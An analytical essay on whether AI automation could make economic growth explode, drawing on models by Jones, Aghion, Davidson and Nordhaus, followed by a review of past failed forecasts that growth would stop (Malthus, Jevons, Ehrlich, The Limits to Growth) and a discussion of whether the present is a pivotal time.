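In a Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Vinding argues that the fastest growth in history may already be over. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1965, yet it grows much more slowly now than it did then. Before the 1960s, three doublings had always brought faster growth, apart from brief fluctuations. In 2017 Vinding wrote that it would be overconfident to put the chance of a new growth record above 90%. In the essay's 2022 update, Vinding concluded that we should not expect growth much faster than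 today's to last.

The comparison is good evidence that the old acceleration has stopped, but weaker evidence about what comes next. Population growth has more than halved since 1965, which accounts for almost half of the fall in world economic growth. The end of rapid catch-up in Europe and Japan accounts for some of the rest. The supposed rule that growth rises with each doubling also rests on few cases. Roodman's series contains fewer than nine doublings between 10,000 BCE and 1820, and the early figures are too poor to show whether growth rose each time.

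The decline has also been slower than in Vinding's illustrative model, in which growth falls in roughly the same way it rose. The model resembles Philippon's in that the world economy eventually adds a nearly constant amount each year, about $3 trillion in 1990 prices.

In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding adds that many machines are close to their physical limits and that the fastest supercomputers have improved more slowly since the early 2010s. Vinding also wrote that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs appeared to have stopped growing after 2018, but it has since grown enormously.

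### What falling research productivity implies

Growth can hold steady or rise while research productivity falls, if the number of researchers grows fast enough. In Bloom and colleagues' equation, if research productivity falls by 5% a year and the number of researchers grows by 5%, growth stays the same. If the number of researchers grows by 10% a year instead, a growth rate of 1% would rise to 2% after about 14 years. The essay *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that ideas have become harder to find over history, but people have also become better at finding them, and over the long run growth has sped up.

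The acceleration would not sustain itself, because faster growth uses up the easier ideas sooner. In Charles Jones's theory, income eventually grows only about a third as fast as the number of researchers. To keep growth accelerating, research effort would have to grow at an ever faster rate. The number of human researchers is unlikely to grow that way, because the world's population is heading for a peak. If research continues to depend on people, the evidence therefore favours a gradual slowdown over steady growth for centuries or explosive growth.

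A gradual slowdown would make the present more unusual compared with the long future. If growth of 2% a year continued for another 8,000 years, this century would be one of about eighty similar ones. If growth instead faded to almost nothing by 2200, fast growth would have lasted only about four centuries. In that case, growth might have peaked in the 1960s rather than the 2020s, but those decades are only sixty years apart, which is less than 1% of a ten-thousand-year period.

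## Whether automation would restart acceleration

The case for a gradual slowdown assumes that people keep doing the research. If machines could do it, a richer economy could build more of them. This would restore the link between output and the number of researchers, which broke when birth rates fell.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) treats labour as one of the inputs that used to grow when output did. AI that could replace workers would also grow with output. It could multiply much faster than people, because a copied program can start work as soon as there is a computer to run it, while a child takes about twenty years to become a worker.

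### Machines that make machines

In a review revised in 2025, the economists Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production from automating research. If machines did all the work of production, including building more machines, growth would rise dramatically. Automating research as well would speed up the change, but automating research alone might not cause it.

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model both kinds in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). (Charles Jones's theory of research and population appeared earlier.) With production fully automated, output depends only on the number of machines and the level of technology. Suppose people invest 20% of output, machines produce output worth 40% of their value each year, 5% of them wear out annually, and technology improves by 2% a year. At first, the stock of machines grows by 3% a year and output by 5%.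 Growth then speeds up because better technology makes each machine more productive, which leaves more output to invest. Output growth reaches 13% a year after 35 years and 29% after 70, even if machines do no research.

In this case growth rises without limit but is finite at every date. A true singularity requires machines to help with research too.

### The condition for an explosion

A simplified version of the model has two equations:

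Y = A·Kᵃ·L¹⁻ᵃ

growth rate of A = c·Kᵇ / Aʰ

Y is output, A is technology, K is capital (machines, computers and buildings) and L is the number of workers. The shares of tasks that machines do are a in producing goods and b in research. The number h measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant that includes the human researchers. The numbers of workers and researchers stay fixed, and people invest a constant share of output. Growth becomes explosive if

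b / ((1 − a)·h) > 1

To see why, suppose machines do 90% of the tasks in both production and research, and technology improves by 1%. The improvement raises output, some of which pays for more machines, which raise output again, until there are 10% more machines. Since machines do 90% of research, research effort rises by about 9%. Jones estimates that h is about 3 for the modern American economy, so this extra effort can keep technology growing at its old rate until technology is 3% higher. The first 1% leads to another 3%, which leads to another 9%, and growth speeds up.

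With less automation, each round can be weaker than the one before:

| Goods tasks automated | Research tasks automated | Extra machines from a 1% gain in technology | Further gain in technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 75% | 4% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 3% |

If the two shares are equal, the threshold is 75%. An explosion therefore doesn't require machines to do everything. But automating research alone isn't enough if h is 3, because even with no human researchers, machines would have to do more than two-thirds of the work of producing goods. (The published proof of the general condition contained a mistake, which Trammell found and corrected. The result still holds.)

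The value of h could be different for machines. Ideas get harder to find partly because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, and an AI could absorb far more of what is already known than a person could. Another reason is that researchers find the easiest ideas first. Aghion and colleagues write that AI might be better at finding ideas but would not change which ideas there are to find.

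### When a few tasks hold back the rest

The condition above also assumes that a large increase in some tasks can make up for a shortage of others. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far this is possible. It is 0 if tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The equations above set it to 1. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the tasks that improve slowly eventually limit the whole economy.

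Jones calls such tasks "weak links" in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Suppose half the economy's tasks, X, become infinitely productive while the other half, Z, stay the same. Both start at 1. If σ is 0.5, output is given by

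1/Y = ½/X + ½/Z

As X becomes infinite, the first term on the right disappears. That leaves 1/Y = ½, so output only doubles. The table shows how much output rises for smaller improvements and other values of σ:

| Productivity in the automated half | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 times | 1.33 times | 1.41 times |
| 10 times | 1.34 times | 1.82 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 1.35 times | 1.98 times | 10 times |
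| Infinite | 1.35 times | 2 times | Infinite |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same reasoning to work that a person could do remotely at a computer, which they assume makes up a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, making all of this work infinitely productive would raise output by just 18%.

These calculations leave out what happens to the people whose work the machines take over. In the example with two halves, if all the workers and equipment from the first half moved to the second and were equally productive there, output would reach 2.7 or 4 times its original level, which is double the earlier figures but still a finite gain.

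Weak links also explain how two centuries of automation could leave growth steady. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines end up doing almost everything, but their products become so cheap that capital's share of income settles at about a third. Growth settles at a constant rate, and the industries that automated first, such as farming, make up a shrinking share of the economy.

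If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which they improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that caring for a dementia patient through a confused night may remain a human task for decades. If 5% of tasks stayed human forever and the rest became infinitely productive, output would rise about 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, and later growth would be slow.

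Physical limits could constrain growth even if machines did every task. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, but thermodynamics limits how efficient power stations can be. An AI that improved its own intelligence without limit would still need energy and materials. Aghion and colleagues also point out that if some steps in research still need people and each invention makes the last one obsolete almost at once, firms can't earn back what they pay those people.

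The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* addresses a related objection, that automation will spread too slowly for growth to explode. It argues that a slow spread is unlikely to prevent an explosion because much of the gain comes at the end, when automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Its examples assume that full automation would multiply output by 100. Spread evenly over a century, that gain would add 4.7% a year to growth. To add 30% a year, it would have to happen within about 18 years. The argument is persuasive if machines can do everything, but it gives no reason to expect the last tasks to be automated soon.

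### Two models from 2026

Explosive growth is possible in many models of AI and the economy. Jones and Tonetti list seven earlier works that raise the possibility, including one from the research group Epoch AI. They add an estimate, based on history, of how fast growth would accelerate.

They first calculate how much past automation mattered. Since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) would have been at least 87% lower.

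The evidence for this is weaker than its precise numbers make it seem. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If automation happened at half the estimated rate, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people.

They then simulate two futures. In one, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business as a whole. Growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches almost 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some tasks.

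The fast version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate. Like Roodman's projection, it therefore skips the early part of the acceleration and probably puts the explosion too early, at least if AI's effects build up from today's growth rate.

The slow version also depends on the unlikely assumption that population grows by 1% a year forever. Its feedback strength, which plays the same role as the number in the explosion condition, is 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth eventually climbs to 19% a year with this population growth, but would fade away with a constant population. If machines could do every task, growth would explode even in the slow version, though not this century.

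Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a much more dramatic result. In their model, progress in one research sector can speed up research in others. Better software, for example, can speed up research on chips, and vice versa. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

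The six-year figure follows from the simulation's assumptions and is not a forecast. The simulation starts from full automation of software research, so it doesn't predict when that will happen. It also assumes that recent AI trends will continue through a period of much faster change than the one that produced them.

The two papers disagree less about theory than their results suggest. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if machines take over tasks quickly enough, and the same is true in Jones and Tonetti's fast version. They disagree mainly about how quickly machines will take over tasks. Past automation may be a poor guide to that speed if AI can learn new tasks without engineers designing a machine for each one.

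AI progress could also accelerate without output accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a chance of about 50% that AI improving its own software would be enough to keep AI progress accelerating. It gives 65% for AI improving chip technology and 80% for AI expanding chip production, each considered alone. These judgements are only about AI progress, which could have a limited effect on output if the weak links are in nursing or construction.

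### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist William Nordhaus took a different approach and asked what we would see in economic data if a singularity were coming. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, assumes that computers and other information capital improve by 10% a year and can replace labour fairly easily, with an elasticity of 1.25. Growth then rises slowly for decades and goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. The model suggests six signs to look for, which Nordhaus checked against American data up to about 2015:

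| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, with estimates close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | Negative, with a peak in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Weakly positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Weakly positive |
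| Productivity is surging outside the technology industries, where better computers would show up even if statistics missed them | Negative |

Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity is growth of 20% a year, which the model passes when capital receives about 80% of income. Extending the two positive trends in a straight line put that point about a century or more away. The version Nordhaus published in 2021 also tentatively concluded that a singularity is not near.

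More recent evidence on some of these signs changes little. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, capital's share of income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, an increase of about 0.4 percentage points a year. At that rate it would reach 80% around 2120. Jones and Tonetti also cite a 2025 estimate by the economist Alwyn Young that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5. That estimate would turn Nordhaus's ambiguous result into a negative one. Growth in American output per person hasn't clearly accelerated either.

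The tests are good evidence that an explosion had not begun, but weak evidence about when one might. They measure how well past machines could replace people, and a machine that needs no human help could be very different. In Nordhaus's example, going from two pilots to one in an aircraft doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes pilots as a limit on output. Growth could also accelerate without some of the signs the tests look for. In the central case of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's share of income stays nearly constant as growth accelerates.

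### What forecasters expect

Most economists' estimates of how much AI will add to growth over the next decade are far below explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points. After ten years, AI would have raised productivity by less than 1% on the first estimate and by about 7% on the second. The OECD doesn't forecast an acceleration in world growth up to 2028 either.

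Some people who follow AI closely expect much faster growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It reports 13% growth for that year in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, up from the March version of their paper, and attributes the remaining gap mainly to earlier automation.

Expectations for AI research are closer to the assumptions of the explosive models. Davidson and colleagues report that AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own research. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates at least a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also expects a fully automated research system by 2028. Lermen advises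 keeping in mind that such statements come from companies that sell AI. Even if both predictions came true, the explosion condition would still require machines to do much of the work outside AI research.

### How soon an acceleration would be visible

Automated AI research could arrive well before any change in GDP. The software industry produces only about 2% of American output, so even a huge improvement in it would barely raise GDP until other industries used the results. A boom in building data centres would raise GDP immediately, but wouldn't show that AI had made anyone more productive. Faster productivity growth across many industries, lasting several years, would be much better evidence of that than a rise in total output.

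A single year of fast growth would be little evidence of acceleration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds only two recent years, 2004 and 2021, in which American growth exceeded 3.5%. The first came at the start of a housing bubble and the second during the recovery from the pandemic.

The smaller the rise in average growth, the longer it would take to detect. Suppose growth typically differs from its average by two percentage points in any one year, and we want to be about 95% sure that the average has risen from 2%. Detecting a rise to 5% would take two years, a rise to 3% about 16, and a rise to 2.5% more than 60. Growth in Jones and Tonetti's slow version reaches 2.5% only in 2075. Their three long-run futures for that version (explosion, steady acceleration and eventual stagnation) are almost identical for the next 75 years, so we could not distinguish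 them by measuring growth in that time.

A fast acceleration would be obvious much sooner. If the growth rate rose from 2% to 30% over six years, increasing by the same proportion each year, it would double about every year and a half and reach nearly 8% after three years. Jones and Tonetti's fast version has growth above 6% by 2030. If American growth is still close to 2% then, that version will have been wrong, but explosive growth could still come later.

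## Past predictions that growth would stop

People began predicting that growth would soon end before most of it had happened. Several of the best-known predictions gave a date or a mechanism that we can now check. Both are worth checking, because a forecaster can be right about an outcome for the wrong reason.

### Food and coal

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that population always tends to outgrow its food supply. He supposed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food output rises by at most a fixed amount in the same period. He started with a billion people, roughly the world's population at the time. After 225 years, there would be enough food for ten times as many people, but unchecked growth would have multiplied the population by 512. Malthus concluded that poverty and early death would keep the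 population down, and that most people would stay poor.

By 2023, the end of those 225 years, the world had about 8 billion people, who on average ate better than people had in 1798, so food output had grown more than eightfold. That is fairly close to the tenfold rise Malthus gave as an upper limit. He was more wrong about population, because people had fewer children as they grew richer. According to ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), Malthus was writing at the start of Britain's demographic transition and mistook a temporary burst of growth for a permanent tendency.

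Malthus's theory fits the centuries before he wrote better than those after. English wages between 1300 and 1630 rose when population fell and fell when it recovered, much as the theory implies. His essay appeared in 1798, just as that pattern was breaking down, so anyone at the time who expected the future to resemble the previous thousand years would also have missed the acceleration that followed.

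The economist William Stanley Jevons made a more precise forecast in *The Coal Question* (1865). British coal output was growing by about 3.5% a year. At that rate it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2,607 million in 1961, and by 1970 the country would have used more coal than geologists thought it could reach. Jevons expected coal to become expensive as mines got deeper, not to run out. The higher cost would slow Britain's progress within a century and help countries with cheaper coal to overtake it.

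British coal output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons, a ninth of the figure Jevons calculated for 1961, and has since fallen almost to nothing. Other countries did overtake Britain, but the British economy is now more than six times as large as it was in 1913, because oil, gas and other sources of energy replaced coal. Jevons had considered petroleum and judged its supply too limited to matter.

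### Satisfied wants and weak investment

John Maynard Keynes expected growth to lose its importance once people had most of what they needed. His essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930) predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. People might then work 15 hours a week.

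Four years before the end of Keynes's forecast period, output per person is about six times its 1930 level in the United States and between four and five times in Britain. Few long-range economic forecasts have done so well, and Keynes made this one early in the Depression. His prediction about work has failed, since a normal full-time week is still more than twice as long as he expected. People took most of the gains as extra goods and services and the rest as free time. Keynes had recognized one possible reason for this, that the wish to be better off than other people may have no limit.

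In a lecture in December 1938, when nearly a fifth of American workers were unemployed, the American economist Alvin Hansen argued that businesses had invested heavily in the nineteenth century because the population was growing, new land was opening up and inventions such as railways needed a lot of capital. Since then, population growth had slowed and the land had been settled. Hansen predicted that without new reasons to invest, the economy would suffer from "secular stagnation", with weak recoveries and lasting unemployment.

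Unemployment fell below 2% during the Second World War, and birth rates then rose sharply. American output per person grew by 2.5% a year between 1950 and 1973. This long boom is better evidence against Hansen than the wartime recovery. He had recommended heavy government spending as the cure for stagnation, so the wartime recovery alone doesn't refute him, but the boom continued after military spending had fallen far below its wartime peak. Gordon's more recent forecast of slow American growth has also been too low so far.

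### Famine in the 1970s

The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. *Betting planet revisited* (2011) lists two of Ehrlich's other claims, that a billion people would starve and that the United States would be in an "age of scarcity" by 1985.

Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed several million people in the 1970s, a small fraction of the number Ehrlich predicted. World population rose from 3.7 billion in 1970 to 6.1 billion in 2000 without a general shortage of food. Grain output per person in developing countries rose by about 20%, according to figures cited in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008). Farmers achieved this with fertiliser, irrigation and new varieties of wheat and rice. The new wheat was already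 spreading in India and Pakistan when Ehrlich's book came out, so the rise in yields was not a response to his warning.

Ehrlich continued to argue that there were too many people. In *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), including Ehrlich, put the sustainable population at about 2.5 billion. They took this number from the size of the population when its growth rate was highest between 1800 and 1949, not from measurements of food, water or energy. Growth later slowed as numbers rose, which they treated as a sign of pressure on the environment. But growth would also have slowed if richer and better-educated parents wanted fewer children, so the calculation can't show that the Earth is overcrowded.

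### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The economist Julian Simon believed that human ingenuity would make resources cheaper over time, and offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted in 1980. They chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference if the metals' total price, adjusted for inflation, rose between September 1980 and September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay Simon if it fell.

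All five became cheaper. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows recounts that Ehrlich owed $576.07 and posted a cheque in October 1990. *Luck or insight* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) puts the fall in the basket's real price at 36%. The two figures agree because Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars. American prices had risen by about 58%, so the original $1,000 was worth about $1,580 in 1990 dollars, and $576 is 36% of that.

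Tin and tungsten accounted for most of the fall. By Voronoi's figures, they lost more than 60% of their value and copper about 20%, while nickel and chromium were only slightly cheaper. Tin had been expensive in 1980 partly because an international cartel was supporting its price, and the price crashed when the cartel ran out of money in 1985. Metal prices reflect politics and demand as well as scarcity.

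*Luck or skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. Simon had picked one of the 15 best decades for his side. The result is less decisive than it sounds because the periods overlap. A bet that starts in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1951, so the data contain only about ten separate decades. An earlier study cited in the paper used ten separate decades, and Simon would have won five of them.

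Longer bets also have different winners depending on when they end. These results come from *Betting planet revisited* and from Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*:

| Period | Real prices of the five metals |
|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | All lower, so Simon wins |
| 1980–2011 | Basket higher, so Ehrlich wins |
| 1980–2024 | Copper and chromium higher, the other three lower |
| 1900–1999 | Simon wins |
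| 1900–2024 | Copper and nickel lower, the other three higher |

According to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet*, Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data concluded that the prices of the five metals in the Simon-Ehrlich bet were not very different in 2022 from what they were in 1900. This longer comparison is more informative than any single decade. World population grew about fivefold over the period and output grew by far more, so if metals had been close to limiting growth, their prices should have risen strongly. The evidence also gives little support to Simon's stronger claim that resources keep getting cheaper.

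### What *The Limits to Growth* predicted

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) made the most elaborate forecast of this kind. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, working for an international discussion group called the Club of Rome, used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. The model treats the world as a single region and all minerals and fuels as a single stock.

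In the model, collapse comes from how these quantities affect one another. Turner explains that extracting resources takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half the stock is gone. The share then rises steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the stock is left. This leaves too little capital to replace worn-out factories or supply farms, so industrial output falls, then food, then population. Delays make the fall worse, because pollution can take decades to cause damage and people respond too late.

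The team ran the model under different assumptions. Later researchers have mostly compared four of these scenarios with real data:

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Relationships stay as they were from 1900 to 1970 | Collapse as resources run short |
| Doubled resources | Twice the original stock | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Almost unlimited resources, 75% recycling, far less pollution, doubled crop yields | Collapse delayed until late in the century |
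| Stabilized world | Similar technology, two-child families and a limit on industrial output | No collapse |

*The Limits to Growth* did not predict collapse by 2000, though many people believe it did. In its standard run, growth continues through the twentieth century and into the first decades of the twenty-first. Industrial output begins to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to Resilience. The mistaken belief probably comes from a table of mineral reserves. Turner found that critics had quoted the column showing how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing, and had ignored the next column, which allowed for larger reserves. The United Nations Environment Programme repeated the error in 2002.

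Two closely related forecasts had earlier dates. The first came from the engineer Jay Forrester's model, on which World3 was based. In a 1973 passage quoted by Keen (2020), Nordhaus complained that this model had living standards peaking in 1990. The second came from the Limits team's 1992 sequel, which used an updated model. Nordhaus (1992) reports in *Lethal Model 2* that in the sequel's main scenario, food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next thirty years, while industrial output per person peaks in about 2010. Food supply per person has instead risen by about a tenth since 1994, and industrial output per person kept rising after 2010. Meadows and colleagues always described their scenarios as illustrations of how the system behaves, not as exact predictions. But this scenario was meant to show what would happen without major changes in policy, and it was wrong about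 food within a few years.

### Comparisons with later data

Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. It was within about 5% for food per person and 15% for industrial output per person in 2000. Population also matched closely, partly because birth and death rates had both fallen faster than in the model and the two errors cancelled out.

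Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* compared the 2004 version of the model with data up to about 2019. This time the stabilized-world scenario fitted worst. The best fits were the doubled-resources scenario, which ends in collapse, and the comprehensive-technology scenario, which ends in a moderate decline. Herrington could not tell which of these two the world was following, because for several quantities the scenarios diverge only after 2020 (Club of Rome, *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*, 2021).

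In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the model to match the past fifty years. A computer program varied 35 of the model's settings and kept the values that brought it closest to the data. In the new version, resource shortages cause a collapse between 2024 and 2030. Its average error is 18% lower than the standard run's, though it fits worse for food and has twice the error for human welfare. The program also raised the share of working-age people in the labour force from 75% to an impossible 102%, so at least part of the better fit comes from using unrealistic settings to match the data.

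None of these comparisons tests the predicted collapse. The blog Information Transfer Economics (2018) points out that until about 2030 the scenarios show little more than steady growth, so earlier data can't reveal the size or timing of a later collapse. A model with no collapse could fit just as well. Nebel and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the timing of the peak is unreliable and that the model's relationships apply only while its main quantities are still rising.

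The main test of these scenarios is happening now. World output is still growing by more than 3% a year. If industrial output is still rising in the early 2030s, both the standard run and the recalibrated version will have been wrong, although the doubled-resources scenario could take longer to rule out.

Researchers at the University of Sussex also tested the model by starting it in 1850 instead of 1900, and found that the simulated world collapsed by 1970, according to the blogger eoinaldo in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*. This is a serious problem because it suggests that the model produces a collapse about a century after it starts, whatever the state of the world. Sources disagree about how easily the collapse can be removed. Foresight Institute's *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian apocalypticism* claims that changing three settings by 10% is enough. Herrington replies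 that when Turner repeated the runs from such critical studies, the paths changed but the world still overshot and collapsed.

Economists' strongest objection to *The Limits to Growth* was that its model, World3, had no prices. Solow argued that when a resource becomes scarce its price rises, which leads people to use less of it, look for more and switch to alternatives. The history of metals and coal supports his argument. Pollution is different, because people can often pollute without paying for the damage. Nordhaus made this distinction in 1992, and considered environmental damage and political failure more likely limits than a shortage of minerals. One of the book's most accurate forecasts, which came from a separate projection and not from World3, was that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370.

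### What the successes and failures have in common

Malthus, Jevons, Ehrlich and the standard run of *The Limits to Growth* all started with a limited resource, such as land, coal, food or minerals, and underestimated how far people could replace it, produce more of it or need less of it. A short horizon doesn't explain all of these errors, since Jevons allowed a century. Keynes and Hansen instead expected people to run out of things to want or reasons to invest, but new products and larger families proved them wrong.

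The successful forecasts were mostly about one quantity, not the whole economy. British coal output peaked, as Jevons's argument implied it must. In 1945 the demographer Frank Notestein argued that birth rates would eventually fall in poorer countries as they had in Europe. They did, and population growth has slowed, but Notestein expected only about 3.3 billion people in 2000, roughly half the true number. Forecasts about one quantity are safer because people can substitute one resource for another. If coal becomes expensive, people burn more oil instead, so coal output peaks while the economy keeps growing.

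Population could soon become another case where the forecast was right but the cause was wrong. In the standard run, it peaks before 2050. *Watching Population Bomb*, a post on the physicist's blog Do the Math, extends the pre-pandemic slowdown and projects a peak of 8.5 to 8.8 billion between 2033 and 2042, half a century earlier than the UN expects. But if population does peak that early, it will be because people had fewer children. In the standard run, it falls because food and health services fail and death rates rise. A peak in the 2030s would therefore not be evidence that the model was right about collapse.

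Forecasts of imminent acceleration have also failed. In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (no relation to Julian) predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In the same year the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that, before 2000, someone would build a machine far more intelligent than any person. Curves fitted to past output implied that output would become infinite in 1987 and 2004, and the 1960 population equation implied that population would do so last month. Since 1950, expecting growth of a few percent a year would have been more accurate than nearly all the forecasts that growth would stop or accelerate. The same expectation would have been badly wrong in 1798, so it works only between changes of growth regime, and we can't predict from the record when the next change will come.

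### Whether the record weakens the case for long-run limits

Karnofsky's argument about atoms differs from these predictions in two ways. It doesn't depend on a particular resource, so finding a substitute for oil or copper wouldn't refute it. It also doesn't require growth to stop soon. The calculation assumes 8,200 years of growth, and the 228 years since Malthus's essay are less than 3% of that, so the growth since 1798 wouldn't count against the argument even if someone had made it then.

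The record of failed predictions is a better reason to doubt that growth will end soon. Forecasters have repeatedly found a real limit and then greatly underestimated how long people would take to reach it or how easily they could get round it. The same doubt would apply to Murphy's physical limits if anyone treated them as a forecast for this century, which Murphy does not. In UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*, Murphy warns that past success is a poor guide because the Earth has never before had to support 8 billion people with rising demands. The warning is reasonable, but every generation since Malthus could have given a similar one about its own record population.

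Some warnings may have failed because people acted on them. Governments adopted the kind of spending Hansen recommended, and many promoted birth control. A warning that failed for this reason is not much of an error if its author said what would prevent the outcome, as Hansen did. This defence does not apply to Ehrlich's prediction of famines in the 1970s, because he wrote that no action could prevent them.

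Another difficulty is that only survivors can look back at failed predictions of disaster. Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is well so far. The difficulty matters little for most of the predictions here, because stagnation, mass famine or a halving of the population would have left plenty of people alive to record that the forecaster was right. There is no record of such a case on a world scale.

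Human extinction is the exception, because nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction of it. If the risk of extinction had been 0.1% a year since 1798, humanity would have had about an 80% chance of reaching 2026. At 1% a year, the chance would have been only about 10%. In either case, anyone alive to check would find that every past prediction of extinction had failed.

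## Whether an unusual growth rate makes the present a pivotal time

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". One reason he gave was that, after two centuries of scientific discovery, "the world has never changed as fast". He expected people to gain even greater powers to transform their surroundings and themselves. If they acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill, who quotes the passage, points out that Parfit never argues in his books for the claim that we live at the hinge of history.

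The claim that the world has never changed as fast was slightly out of date in 2011 if speed is measured by growth rate, because growth in world output had peaked in the 1960s. Measured over centuries, the claim is true, but it would also be true at almost any point in an accelerating history. Growth in the 1780s was very slow by modern standards, yet people alive then could have said the same thing, as could their children and grandchildren. Showing that the present differs from the future as well as the past therefore requires an argument about limits to growth.

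Speed also plays only a small part in Parfit's passage. He thought the next few centuries would be decisive because they are dangerous and the danger should fall once people have settled other planets.

### Speed, stakes and power

A time can be unusual because change is fast, because the stakes are high, or because people have the power to affect the outcome. Only that power makes a time pivotal, and neither fast change nor high stakes guarantees it.

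As Japan caught up with richer countries after 1950, it grew much faster than economies at the technological frontier have over any comparable period, but few people would call those decades in Japan the hinge of history. A large asteroid heading for Earth in 1600 would have made the stakes enormous even though the world economy was growing slowly, but nobody could have detected or stopped it.

A few people can also shape later centuries when the economy is hardly growing. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival states, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill quotes him as a warning that people overrate the importance of their own time. Qin unified China in 221 BC, and although the dynasty fell fifteen years later, its successors kept much of its system of government.

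### From fast growth to influence

MacAskill nevertheless considers rapid economic and technological progress the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential. If growth of even 2% a year can't last another 10,000 years, the period of unusually fast growth must fall within roughly the 10,000 years that began with industrialization. So if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time in history falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in these 10,000 years.

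The 10% is an assumption, and it is higher than it looks. If humanity lasts a million years, ten thousand years are 1% of the total, so the assumption gives them ten times their proportional share. If humanity lasts a billion years, about as long as MacAskill expects the Earth to remain habitable, it gives them ten thousand times their share. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that growth is connected with influence.

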